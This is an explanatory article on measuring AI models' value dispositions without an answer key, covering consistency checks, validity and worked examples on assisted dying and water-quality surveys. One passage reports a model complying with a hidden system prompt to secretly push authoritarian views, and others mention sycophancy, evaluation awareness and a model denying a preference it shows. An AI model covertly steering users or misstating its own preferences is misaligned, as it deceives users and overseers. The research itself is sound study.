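# Measuring the value dispositions of AI models when there is no correct answer to score against

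## Dispositions, missing answer keys and what a score can show

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Evaluators usually test one by asking it questions and comparing its replies with an answer key, the set of responses that count as correct. Where nobody has a perfect key, they use the best available one and call it a gold standard. This method works for arithmetic and anatomy, but not for questions such as whether a ballot measure is worth its cost, or how to weigh a dying man's wishes against his family's. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, call accuracy undefined for such questions. They borrow their tools from economists who estimate the value of clean rivers and other goods that have no market price.

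Models answer questions that have no correct answer, and their answers fall into patterns. One model may nearly always decline to take sides on abortion, while another takes a side whenever a user asks. A regulator, or a government department about to buy a model, cannot mark such a pattern right or wrong but can still measure it. Researchers measure these patterns in five main ways. They check whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent, infer a hidden trait from many responses, rank models against each other, compare a model's answers with a population's, or ask experts to judge the answers. Each method rests on assumptions about what a tendency is and how much a score can prove.

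### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A disposition is a model's tendency to respond in a certain way across a stated range of situations. Many AI researchers call this a "propensity". In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a system can do, its capabilities, from what it tends to do, its propensities. They also note that the European Union's code of practice for AI directs evaluators' attention to propensities.

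More capability helps, or at least does no harm, whereas too much or too little of a disposition can do damage. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average the three options pay $10, $15 and $5. A reckless agent goes for the $500, a timid one takes the certain $10, and only an agent with a moderate attitude to risk picks the 50% chance of $30, which pays best on average. Success rises with capability and stays high, but it peaks within an "ideal band" of risk aversion and falls on either side.

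The width of the band depends on the task. Suppose an agent likes red and must choose between a red pot holding $100 and a blue pot holding $101. Even a slight preference for red costs it a dollar. If the blue pot holds $200, the agent can like red a good deal and still choose the blue pot. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues model this statistically by extending item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams.

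Both examples still have an answer key, because more money is better than less, and that determines where performance peaks. The larger battery that Romero and colleagues built from the same method covers 28 propensities, including values such as tradition and security, and every item has a "keyed" option, the action that serves a stated objective. Such an item can show how strongly a value pulls a model away from its objective, but scoring it against the key presupposes that the objective should come first. For contested value behaviour, meaning behaviour that informed people judge differently because they hold different values, people agree that a model could lean too far but disagree about where "too far" begins.

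Low capability can also be mistaken for a disposition. A model that writes a weak speech against a bill may favour the bill, or it may know few of the arguments against it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the opposite case, a system that is able to assign staff to tasks in the most productive way. It does so when gender and age play no part, but makes mistakes when they do.

### One answer is not a disposition

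*Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a question about whether assisted suicide should be punishable by law. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from OpenAI and Google, both leaned towards yes in Japanese and no in English. An evaluator who asked once, in one language, would have reported a firm view, and using the other language could have reversed it.

Those models are old, but later work finds the same fragility. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compares each model's answer to a direct question with its answers under four other ways of prompting. A Mistral model changed its stance on 19 of 24 political issues, while Grok-3-mini was the most consistent. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to rate government actions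 that restrict a right, and the ratings shifted with the language, the answer format and the persona in the instructions. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), models play games about shared resources in which the prompt mentions a default choice. GPT-5.4 rejected a plainly bad default under one wording and settled on it under another. GPT-5.1 settled on it under both the original wording and a rewording that led most of the other models away from it. So some models do have a steady tendency here, but testing only one wording cannot show which ones.

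Answers also vary by chance, because most models choose their words partly at random. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) gave each model every questionnaire item ten times in *AuAu*, a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies. With fixed answer options, Gemini 3 Flash gave its most frequent answer in about 95% of the runs, while EuroLLM 9B did so in about half.

A disposition is therefore an average over many replies, and a formula shows what goes into it:

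D(M) = Σ w(s) · r(M, s)

Here s is a situation in the stated range, and r(M, s) is model M's average reply in that situation over repeated runs, coded as a number, for example −1 for "against", 0 for "no side" and +1 for "in favour". The weights w(s) add up to 1 and set how much each situation counts. The evaluator chooses the range, the weights and the coding, and different choices can give a different D for the same model. Averaging also hides spread. A model that is always in favour in Japanese and always against in English scores 0 over the two equally weighted languages, the same as a model that never takes a side.

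### Two models that score alike until the instructions change

Einwiller and colleagues show why the uncertainty range matters. They asked 17 models to respond in free text to statements from questionnaires on authoritarianism, and had three other models judge whether each response agreed. Two Russian models had similar rates of authoritarian responses, 15.1% for YandexGPT 5 Lite 8B and 16.8% for QVikhr 3 8B. The uncertainty intervals start at about 4% for one model and 6% for the other, and both extend to 34%, so the two models can't be told apart on these figures.

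The team then added a system prompt (standing instructions that a service's operator can place before the user's messages) telling the model to secretly push authoritarian views. On a scale from −1 (full disagreement with the authoritarian position) to +1 (full agreement), QVikhr's average rose by 0.721, while YandexGPT's rose by 0.001, which is indistinguishable from no change.

Whether QVikhr or YandexGPT is the more authoritarian model depends on the range of situations being averaged. In ordinary use with no special instructions, the data show no difference between them. When half the weight goes to situations with a hostile operator, QVikhr's average rises by about 0.36 and YandexGPT's doesn't change. A report that compares the two therefore has to state the range it used.

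Even a steady score doesn't show why a model held steady. Einwiller and colleagues do not know why YandexGPT's score did not change, and a model that ignored all system prompts would have produced the same number. Claude Haiku 4.5, the other model that resisted, refused 67% of fixed-option items under the hostile prompt, up from 17%, and in some replies it openly rejected the hidden instructions. The difference would matter a great deal to a buyer who wants a model that follows legitimate instructions but resists the hostile prompt.

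### Model A and the assisted dying question

On 11 September 2026 the British House of Commons voted 286 to 270 against a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales choose an assisted death. The Commons had passed an almost identical bill by 23 votes the year before, but that bill stalled in the unelected House of Lords (Pylas, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England*, Associated Press). The government took no position and let members vote by conscience.

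Model A is an invented assistant that a public health service is thinking of buying, and all the figures given for it are invented too. People will ask it about assisted dying in many ways. One student wants a speech in favour of legalisation, and another wants one against. A carer asks how Model A would vote. A woman with months to live asks what the law allows, and then what Model A would do in her place. People disagree about whether the law should change. They also disagree about how an assistant should handle the question, and a correct answer about the law would not settle that. Some want the assistant never to take a side, some find it evasive when it dodges a frank question from an adult, and some would object to any reply that treats the two sides as equals.

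### Three reasons why a key can be missing

Some questions have a correct answer that nobody knows yet. The bill covered people with less than six months to live, and one member of Parliament, a cancer surgeon, admitted in the debate to being "as often wrong as I am right" about such prognoses. Even so, each prognosis can be checked within six months. A forecast of how many people would apply in a law's first five years can also be checked once those years have passed.

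At other times people agree on the facts but weigh values differently. Two people may accept the same estimate of how many patients would choose an assisted death freely and how many would do so under pressure from relatives. One may put the freedom of the first group ahead of the danger to the second, while the other puts the danger first, and more statistics may not change either person's mind. The leader of the Catholic Church in England and Wales called the bill "wrong in principle", an objection that would still apply if doctors could predict exactly how long each patient had to live.

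People also disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. Some philosophers hold that "it is wrong to help someone die" is true or false in much the same way as a claim about the world, so one side is mistaken, however sincere. Others hold that such sentences express attitudes or commitments and do not describe an independent fact. On the first view, agreement among careful people who reasoned separately is some evidence of a moral fact, while on the second it shows that they share an outlook.

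A single request to Model A can combine all three causes. The question "Should the bill have passed?" involves a medical forecast, a weighing of freedom against protection, and a puzzle about what "should" refers to. The causes need to be separated because a method that works well for unknown facts can fail badly on the other two.

When n doctors estimate how many months a patient has left, their errors tend to cancel in the average if they are independent and lean neither way. The typical error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the average of a hundred doctors' estimates is ten times as precise as one doctor's estimate. The votes of 556 members of the House of Commons on whether the law should change can be averaged in the same way, which gives 48.6% in favour. But unless there is a true answer from which each member deviates by accident, there is no error to cancel, and the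 average only describes members' opinions. Adding more members would only make that description more exact.

Waiting similarly fails to settle a conflict of values, although the majority view may change. An evaluator can store Model A's prognoses and score them once the outcomes are known. But an evaluator who had used the House of Commons vote as the answer key would have marked support for legalisation correct in 2025 and incorrect in 2026, even though the text voted on was nearly the same.

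Even when a question about values has no correct answer, there is often a correct answer about what a model's reply did. Two careful readers who disagree about assisted dying can usually agree on whether a given reply takes a side. Most measurement in this field relies on separating a reliable description of what the model did from a judgment about whether it should have done it.

### Reliability and validity

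Psychologists have long measured things that no one can check directly, and AI evaluators have adopted their vocabulary. Reliability is how consistent a score is across repeated measurements. Validity is how well evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the score. Validity has several types, and the definitions below largely follow those that Alexander and Kling adapted for language models.

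| Term | What it asks | A test for Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the score hold when someone repeats the measurement? | Do the same requests, run again next week, draw about the same share of replies that take a side? |
| Content validity | Do the tasks cover what the score is supposed to be about? | Do the requests come from patients and carers as well as from students with essays to write? |
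| Construct validity, theoretical | Do replies move with what should matter, in the right direction, and ignore the rest? | If Model A objects to a bill only because of pressure from relatives, does a new safeguard against pressure soften the objection? Does the asker's name leave it unchanged? |
| Construct validity, convergent | Do different ways of measuring the same thing agree? | Do multiple-choice answers, free-text answers and drafted speeches lean the same way? |
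| Criterion validity | Does the score match a measure closer to what the evaluator cares about? | Does it predict what Model A writes to real users of the health service? |

The word "construct" comes from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who set out the idea in 1955. A construct is a quality, such as anxiety, that researchers cannot observe directly but suppose exists in order to explain a pattern in what they can observe. They justify it by testing predictions based on it, for instance that people who score high on an anxiety test will sleep badly before an exam. When the predictions fail, either the test or the idea behind it is at fault. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies this to AI using the example of mathematics. Users care about whether a model can do mathematics rather than how it does on a particular set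 of problems, which is only a noisy sign of that ability.

For Model A the construct might be "a leaning towards personal choice at the end of life". If the model has this leaning, it should also show up in answers to questions beyond the assisted dying bill, such as whether a patient has the right to refuse treatment. The leaning should also be distinct from other tendencies. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) says a test should correlate with tests of similar things and only with those; psychologists call the "only" requirement discriminant validity. If Model A agrees with every statement it receives, a questionnaire made up only of statements in favour of changing the law will record a strong leaning towards choice. Including a few statements against the change would expose this as response bias, a habit of picking one option or one end of a scale regardless of the question.

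Response bias also shows why reliability is not enough, since a model that always picks the last option gives perfectly repeatable scores. In the authoritarianism study, Einwiller and colleagues gave language models 15 questionnaires that researchers had validated on people. They measured each questionnaire's internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers to the different items rise and fall together. With fixed answer options, alpha was 0.95 for one questionnaire and −0.09 for another, so a questionnaire that is reliable for people can be unreliable for models.

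They then tested criterion validity, using as the criterion the share of authoritarian responses when a model carried out realistic writing tasks on political topics. Across 14 models, scores from the fixed answer options had a correlation of 0.01 with that share, which is effectively none. When the same models answered the same statements in free text, the correlation was 0.65. With so few models, the second figure is imprecise, and its interval runs from 0.02 to 0.91. Still, the fixed-option scores would not have helped anyone predict what these models would write in a policy paper. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) similarly warns that the traits models report in themselves, often including low impulsivity, may not carry over to their behavior.

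The measurement theorist Michael Kane argues that validity belongs to an interpretation or use of a score, never to the test alone, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adopts his account for machine learning. On this account, someone who relies on a score should first write down each inference that leads from the observed replies to the conclusion, and then show evidence for each one. Broader conclusions need more inferences, and therefore more evidence. The answers to the authoritarianism questionnaire may support a statement about how these models fill in questionnaires, but they do not support one about the models' policy papers.

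A rival view, the correspondence account, treats validity as a property of the instrument, so a thermometer is valid if it responds to temperature. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats the two accounts as compatible, because the correspondence account describes what measurement is and Kane's describes how anyone could know that it has succeeded. Kane's is more useful to an auditor, who has to defend a particular sentence in a particular report. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) raises the worry that the qualifications on a result are lost once it enters a registry or a platform. For example, "took no side in 60% of English requests without a system prompt" could easily become "neutral" in a procurement database, a claim for which no one has produced evidence.

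### Four kinds of claim

Suppose auditors write 200 English requests in which a member of the public asks Model A for its view on legalising assisted dying. They add no system prompt and run each request ten times. Of the 2,000 replies, 30% favour legalisation, 10% oppose it and 60% take no side. The auditors could report these figures in four quite different sentences.

A descriptive claim is about what a model does under stated conditions, for example, "Asked in English for its view, with no system prompt, Model A favours legalisation in 30% of replies." The auditors must have coded the replies consistently for the claim to hold. If it is about such requests in general, the 200 requests must also be a fair sample of them. The sampling error then depends on how similar the ten replies to each request are. If they vary as much as replies to different requests, the auditors have 2,000 independent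 observations and a margin of about two percentage points either way. The margin rises to more than six points if all ten always agree, because the auditors then have in effect only 200 observations. The claim requires no premise about values beyond the choice of what to count.

A comparative claim sets one model or version beside another, as in "Model A favours legalisation more often than Model B." Besides an accurate description of each model, it requires matching conditions, a difference larger than the noise, and a score that means the same thing for both. Suppose Model A favours legalisation in 30% of its replies and never refuses, while Model B favours it in 20% but refuses half of all requests. Model A favours legalisation more often across all requests, by 30% to 20%, but Model B does so more often when refusals are excluded, by 40% to 30%. The data don't determine which count to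 use, so the auditors have to decide which one reflects the tendency they mean.

The answer format can also change how models compare. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compares replies in ordinary chat with replies in JSON, a format that other software can read. Models that looked identical in chat differed in JSON. When asked for a colour, Anthropic's Fable never said cerulean in chat but always said it in JSON. A health service that feeds Model A's replies into a database should therefore not rely on a ranking obtained in chat.

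A conformity claim is a statement that a model does or does not meet a written rule, for example "Model A breaches the clause in the buyer's contract that forbids the assistant to state a view on a matter of conscience before Parliament." Testing the claim requires the rule, a reading of it that someone can apply to an actual reply, and test conditions that match those the rule covers. It requires a rival model only if the rule names one as the standard of comparison. The parties must decide whether "many people find the case for legalisation compelling" states a view, and whether one breach in 2,000 replies counts or the buyer tolerates 1%. If the health service will run Model A with a system prompt that tells it to stay out of politics, the 30% may be weak evidence of how the product it is buying will behave. Once the parties have settled these points, they again have an answer key, this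 time made by agreement. They can use it to judge whether Model A complied, but not whether the rule is a good one. The rules that regulators have written differ a great deal in how many of these points they settle in advance.

A normative claim is a judgement, such as "It is unacceptable for a public health service to use an assistant that favours legalisation in 30% of its replies." Here the extra premise is a value, which testing cannot supply. One person might hold that a public body should stay neutral on issues where the government lets members of Parliament vote according to their consciences. Another can accept every figure in the audit and reply that a patient who asks a direct question deserves a direct answer, or that 30% is alarming only because the replies favour the wrong side. They agree about Model A's disposition, so more requests or better coding would not resolve their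 disagreement. The auditor can help by recording the value premise on a separate line, with the name of whoever adopted it, so that a reader who rejects the premise can still use the measurement.

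## Consistency checks

An auditor without an answer key can still compare a model's answers with one another. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team must get through the group stage to win, so we know at least one forecast is wrong even before the tournament is played. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this reasoning into a general method for testing AI. They designed it for models that may one day outperform any human judge, but they also applied it to bail decisions, where people disagree about the right answer.

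### What a breach proves

The method rests on a rule of the form

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

The x's are questions and the y's are their true answers. P is a relation among the questions that a person can verify, such as "the event in question 1 cannot happen without the event in question 2". Q is a relation that must then hold among the true answers, here "y₂ is at least as large as y₁". The evaluator, who doesn't know the y's, asks the model the questions and checks whether its answers satisfy Q. If they don't, at least one answer is wrong, though the check cannot show which.

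One counterexample is enough to show that a model is inconsistent. Fluri and colleagues found some even in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. In one position, they played the move the engine recommended for Black, and its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero. They also gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects, along with altered versions that were plainly better or worse. In 78 cases, the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was made worse.

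Software engineers had used the same idea for decades under the name metamorphic testing. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu introduced it in a 1998 report, *Metamorphic Testing* (posted online in 2020), as a way to test programs without an "oracle", a means of determining whether an output is correct. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, uses squaring as an example. A tester who doesn't know the square of 7,391 can still run the program on both 7,391 and −7,391 and check that the results match. Testers can use a single relation like this to check millions of inputs.

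In all these cases except bail, a true answer clearly exists. Fluri and colleagues explicitly assume that the truth is "unknown (but it exists)". That assumption is much harder to defend for "Should the assisted dying bill have passed?", because people weigh values differently and some doubt that there is a correct answer. If there isn't one, a failed consistency check cannot prove that the model answered incorrectly.

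A weaker conclusion still holds if we replace the single true answer with a range of standpoints, each a full set of answers that a thoughtful person could hold. If Q holds within every standpoint, a model that breaches Q has given a set of answers that belongs to none of them. For example, a lenient judge would release both the original suspect and the one with the longer record, and a strict judge would release neither, but nobody would release only the one with the longer record. The breach therefore still counts against the model, even if there is no correct answer about who deserves bail, but it no longer implies that either answer is wrong on its own.

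The drawback is that the evaluator now has to show that Q holds in every standpoint, which is hard for contested questions. Suppose Model A's auditors add a requirement to the assisted dying bill that a judge approve each case. This should increase support from someone who fears that relatives will pressure patients, but reduce it from someone who thinks a dying person should not have to go to court. An auditor who expects Model A's support to rise, and reports an inconsistency when it doesn't, has put their own values into the test. Changing the patient's name from Susan to Sarah is a much safer check, because hardly anyone thinks the name matters. The auditors can also ask Model A for its reasons first and then check whether its answers are consistent with them.

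### Passing by not responding

An invariance check tests whether the answer stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the wording or the order of the options. A directional check tests whether the answer moves in the expected direction when something relevant changes. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used both on commercial software that rates how positive a text is. In one directional check, they added phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets aimed at airlines, and Google's system rated the tweets noticeably more positive in 34.6% of the tests. A coherence check tests whether several answers fit together, for instance whether they could all come from one ranking.

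| Check | Example for Model A | Result for a model that always says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Reword "Should the law change?" | Passes |
| Directional | Remove the only feature of the bill that Model A gave as its reason for supporting it | Passes if the answer may stay put, fails if it has to move |
| Coherence | Ask "Should the law change?" and "Should the law stay exactly as it is?" | Fails, having said yes to both |

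A model that answers yes to every question gets a perfect score on rewording checks because its answer never changes, even if it ignores what the questions ask. So does a model that declines every question. Only checks that require two answers to differ can detect either problem, so a rewording score means little unless the same model also passes some of those checks.

Rewording checks also raise false alarms, because rewording a question may change its meaning. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, using standard language tasks, and on average 18% failed. The group checked 937 of the failures by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults. If that sample is typical, roughly 11% of the tests revealed a real fault. False alarms are probably more common on topics like assisted dying, where "ending treatment" and "letting him die" may describe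 the same event but invite different judgements.

Swapping the order of the options avoids this problem because the words stay the same. Swapping matters a good deal for yes-or-no questions. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* reports that all but one of the models it tested tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, so rephrasing the question could change the decision even when the physical action stayed the same. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, attributes the bias to those surface features rather than to any shift in moral judgement.

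### Six models advise a household on clean rivers

Alexander and Kling make the fullest use of directional checks on questions that have no answer key. Economists who study "stated preferences" ask people how they would vote on a policy at a given cost, and then have to judge the answers without knowing what the policy is worth to anyone. Alexander and Kling examine which of the validity concepts developed in this field carry over to language models.

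Theoretical validity, meaning that answers change as predicted, applies to models unchanged because testing it requires no true value. Reliability is easier to test, since a model can answer the same question hundreds of times, but the tests must also cover changes of model version. Other concepts assume that the respondent has something to lose. Economists compare stated values with real payments, but a model never pays. They also ask whether the format rewards honest answers, which for a model becomes a question about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Finally, they ask whether respondents believe the survey matters. The counterpart for models is evaluation awareness, and whether a model behaves differently when the stakes seem real. Alexander and Kling do not test these last questions.

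The experiment used the text of a survey that Vossler and colleagues published in 2023, in which households in three American river basins voted on plans to improve water quality. Nine scenarios combined three improvements with three regions: the household's own watershed, a distant one of the same size, and the full study region, which is about 25 times larger and contains the household's watershed. Each scenario had versions with ten levels of annual tax, from $20 to $3,000 for five years, and household incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000. Six models voted ten times on every combination, producing 16,200 votes, of which only two were unreadable. The prompt left out the published name of the water-quality scale to make the models less likely to recall the study.

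The prompt also cast the model as an adviser to the household. A person who would pay less for a larger improvement may be confused or tired, but an adviser who recommends paying less for a plan that delivers everything the other plan does, and more, has made a mistake on the client's behalf. This lets Alexander and Kling identify mistakes without a correct answer to score against, and it works well as long as the client wants clean water and doesn't object to anything in the larger plan.

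They read off a model's willingness to pay as the lowest tax at which fewer than half of its votes are yes. As a second measure they fit a curve to the votes,

Pr(yes | t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − βt)))

where t is the tax. At t = α/β the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so α/β is the estimated willingness to pay. If β is close to zero the curve is flat and there is no estimate to report.

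| Model | Yes votes as the tax rises, at a $75,000 income | Is the full region worth at least as much as the local watershed inside it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% even at $3,000 | Mostly no price to compare |
| GPT-4o mini | Still 87% at $3,000 | Mostly no price to compare |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o | Fall for the distant watershed, hardly at all for the household's own | No in five of eight comparisons |
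| Claude Sonnet 5 | Fall to 0% | Yes in every scored comparison |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Fall to 8% | Yes in every scored comparison |

Haiku is close to a model that always says yes. It voted yes in all 600 of its first-round draws, so its answers were perfectly repeatable. It would have advised a family earning $75,000 a year to pay $3,000 a year for any plan offered in that round.

The other predictions hardly separated the models. A plan that contains another should be worth at least as much, and only one comparison violated this, by an amount within the range of noise. A distant watershed should be worth less than the household's own, and this held in all 33 scored comparisons. Willingness to pay never fell as income rose, in 69 comparisons. These results are weaker evidence of consistency than they appear, because the tax stops at $3,000 and many comparisons pass by default when a model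 still votes yes at that amount. Nearly all the information came from the slope of the demand curve and the comparison between the region and the watershed inside it.

Sonnet 5 and Terra passed all of these checks, but at the $75,000 income Sonnet 5's estimates average about four times the human means and Terra's about six times. For a one-level improvement in the local watershed, the human mean is $316 a year, Sonnet 5's estimate is $1,155 and Terra's is $1,623. Both models' estimates also rise at least in proportion to income, and in some cases much faster, while studies of people usually find that willingness to pay rises more slowly than income. Alexander and Kling treat this as a failure of convergent validity and not as proof that the models are wrong, since the human figures are uncertain too.

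Among the older models, the format of a question affected the answers as much as its content did. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked for the highest acceptable tax instead of a vote. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, even though the household had a higher income than the one it told to pay $3,000. Haiku's answers were 2.8 times as high when it could reason before naming a figure.

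The design has gaps, most of which the paper states. The study covers one survey about one good. Ten votes per tax level leave a standard error of about 15 percentage points when the vote is evenly split. The first round was exploratory, and the team fixed its predictions only before the second. Sonnet 5 and Terra ran under undated names, so votes from different weeks may not come from the same model. The most important gap is that the prompt always listed "No" before "Yes". If a model's yes votes fall as the tax rises, a bias towards one option would mostly shift its curve up or down. For Haiku and GPT-4o mini, such a bias could fully explain the flat curve, so until someone tests the reverse order, their votes fit both insensitivity to cost and a bias towards yes.

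### Rankings that appear and disappear

Someone who weighs values against each other should be able to rank them. If they judge lying to be worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty to be worse than disrespect, they should also judge lying to be worse than disrespect. This property is called transitivity, and choices that violate it by going in a circle cannot come from any ranking.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models' choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles. Each model read two one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and picked the worse one. The descriptions covered seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care for others, which gives 21 pairs. Each model judged all 21 pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, so the five models produced 60 sets of choices. The choices fitted a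 single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. Random choices would fit one in only about one set in 400 (7!/2²¹), so the models were not choosing at random. But they followed their rankings loosely, giving at least 90% probability to the higher-ranked option in every pair in only eight sets.

The team then swapped which description came first. In 26 of 30 comparisons, this changed the ranking or changed which choices were inconsistent with it. In one set of Grok's choices, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second-least serious, and most of the ranking reversed. A model that always picks the first item could produce such a flip. If the evaluator orders every pair by the same list, the model's choices form a perfect ranking, which reverses when the evaluator reverses the order. So a model can pass a transitivity check without weighing the items, just as a model that always says yes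 can pass the rewording check.

Evaluators often average over orders and wordings to remove such habits, but Wasson and colleagues found that averaging can also create a ranking that appears in none of the individual sets of prompts. For example, in one set a model might pick x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time, and z over x 60% of the time, which forms a cycle. In another set it might pick y over x 60% of the time, z over y 60% of the time, and x over z 90% of the time, which forms the reverse cycle. On average, it picks x over y, y over z, and x over z 65% of the time each, which gives a ranking that neither set contains. In the real data, four of the five models had a clean ranking after averaging, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets.

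Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported a more optimistic result earlier, in *Utility Engineering*. They had models choose between pairs of outcomes, found circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, and concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Seven principles contain 35 triples, and if each had an independent 1% chance of being circular, about 30% of the sets would still contain at least one circle. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options before they looked for circles. Wasson's team read each choice from the probabilities of the first word and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so its figures may understate how consistent a model is when it can reason first.

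Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the optimistic result more strictly by checking direction and coherence together. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote a "ladder" for each, with seven versions from least to most desirable. They then had models compare every rung with 30 outside statements, 20 times each. A model should pick a higher rung over a given statement at least as often as it picks a lower one. A curve with win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 passes, but a single dip from one rung to the next makes a curve fail. When models compared two rungs of a ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time. Against outside statements, only 59.5% of the curves passed on average, so models that ordered the rungs correctly often didn't follow that order when comparing them with something else. Letting GPT-5.4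 reason first raised its score from 41.3% to 58.6%.

However, a flat curve also passes, because it never dips. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but also the lowest share of curves with a statistically reliable trend, 58%. Some of those flat curves may be sensible, because a slightly better version of a small benefit should not beat saving many lives. Others could come from a model that ignores the rung, and the pass rate counts both as coherent. The study also reports that models did worst on religion and personal freedom, and suggests that they reproduce disagreement in their training text. These results rest on only one ladder for religion and three for personal freedom.

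### From consistent to trustworthy

Consistency is practical to measure because software can detect whether two replies conflict without anyone having to decide which is right. *VAL-Bench* (2025), for example, uses the consistency of a model's expressed beliefs as a measure of value alignment. But it takes several steps to get from agreement between answers to the conclusion that people can rely on the model, and each step can fail.

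It is already doubtful to infer that a model is consistent in general from its results on particular checks. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. The share of serious failures on opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but on reworded questions it rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and it did not clearly change on a check based on the rules of conditional probability. GPT-4 is an old model now, but the problem does not depend on its age, because developers can train a model to pass any check they can name, and its results on other checks may not improve.

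A model can give consistent answers without weighing the case. Alexander and Kling point out that a rule of thumb could pass their tests. For example, an adviser might always recommend paying up to 1.5% of household income for the local watershed and 0.6% for a distant one. Its votes for a plan would fall as the tax rises, and it would pay more when income is higher and less when the watershed is far away. It would never value a larger plan below a smaller one, because it would value them equally. At an income of $75,000, the rule gives $1,125 and $450, close to Sonnet 5's estimates of $1,155 and $462 for the one-level improvement. The percentages were chosen to fit, and Sonnet 5 isn't following exactly this rule, since it values some improvements more than others, but the directional tests would not have detected a model that was.

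People can show the same mixture of order and arbitrariness. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that an irrelevant number, sometimes taken from a person's social security number, strongly influenced how much people said a product was worth to them. Their valuations then varied sensibly with quality and quantity, even though the overall level was arbitrary. Directional checks test only the differences between answers, so they cannot detect an arbitrary level in a model's answers either, and the gap between $316 and $1,623 is a difference in level.

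A model that passes these checks and applies a stable set of values may still have bad values. For example, a triage assistant that always puts richer patients first has perfectly transitive preferences. Mazeika and colleagues report something close to this in practice. They fitted a curve to GPT-4o's choices about saving different numbers of people in different countries, and found that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Wasson's results are a reason to treat the exact rate with caution, because it depends on averaged choices. Mazeika and colleagues add that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly. Ajayi and colleagues agree that trust requires values that are reasonable as well as coherent, but their test measures only coherence.

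An inconsistent model is not always untrustworthy, either. Wasson and colleagues do not count it as a fault when a model's ranking changes with the severity of the violations, because context may properly change which principle matters most. Model A might reasonably give a frank answer to a patient who asks what it would do in her place and a neutral one to a pupil writing an essay. An auditor who treats the two requests as rewordings of one question will record the difference as a failure.

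A model may also answer from different standpoints at different times. For example, the options might be to keep the ban on assisted dying, legalise it with a six-month limit, or legalise it with no time limit. A cautious person may prefer them in that order. A moderate supporter may put the six-month limit first, then no limit, then the ban. Someone who thinks any time limit is arbitrary might put no limit first, then the ban, then the six-month limit. If a model answers from each of these standpoints a third of the time, it prefers the ban to the limit, the limit to no limit, and no limit to the ban, each by two to one. Its overall preferences are circular even though each standpoint has a consistent ranking. The buyer of an assistant that serves people with different values might want it to answer this way. Wasson and colleagues tested for this with a choice model that allows any mixture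 of rankings, and it fitted only 13 of their 60 sets. Mixed standpoints could therefore explain inconsistency in principle, but they explain few of the failures in that study.

### What an auditor can report

Suppose the auditors put 400 questions about assisted dying to Model A twice, reversing the order of the options the second time, and it changes its answer on 36 of them. When they repeat the questions unchanged, it changes its answer on 10. They can then make the descriptive claim that reversing the options changed Model A's answer to 9% of these questions, compared with 2.5% for a plain repeat. The plain repeat is necessary because some answers change by chance. Fluri and colleagues included a plain repeat in their rewording check and found that chance explained less than a fifth of the serious failures.

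Finding no failures is weaker evidence that a model is consistent than finding one is that it's inconsistent. If 300 independent checks turn up no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, and that limit applies only to the kind of check the auditors ran.

To compare the two models' consistency, the auditors would have to run the same checks on both. They would also have to report how often each model gave an answer, and how often that answer changed when it should have. Otherwise, Model B could decline all 400 questions and score better than Model A because it had no reversals.

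These checks are strongest for testing conformity claims, provided that the rule requires consistency. For example, a contract might say that Model A's advice must not depend on the order in which a user lists the options. Advice that reverses when the options are reordered then breaches the contract, and repeating the same prompt unchanged shows how many reversals to attribute to chance. Evaluators can test this without deciding whether, for instance, assisted dying should be legal.

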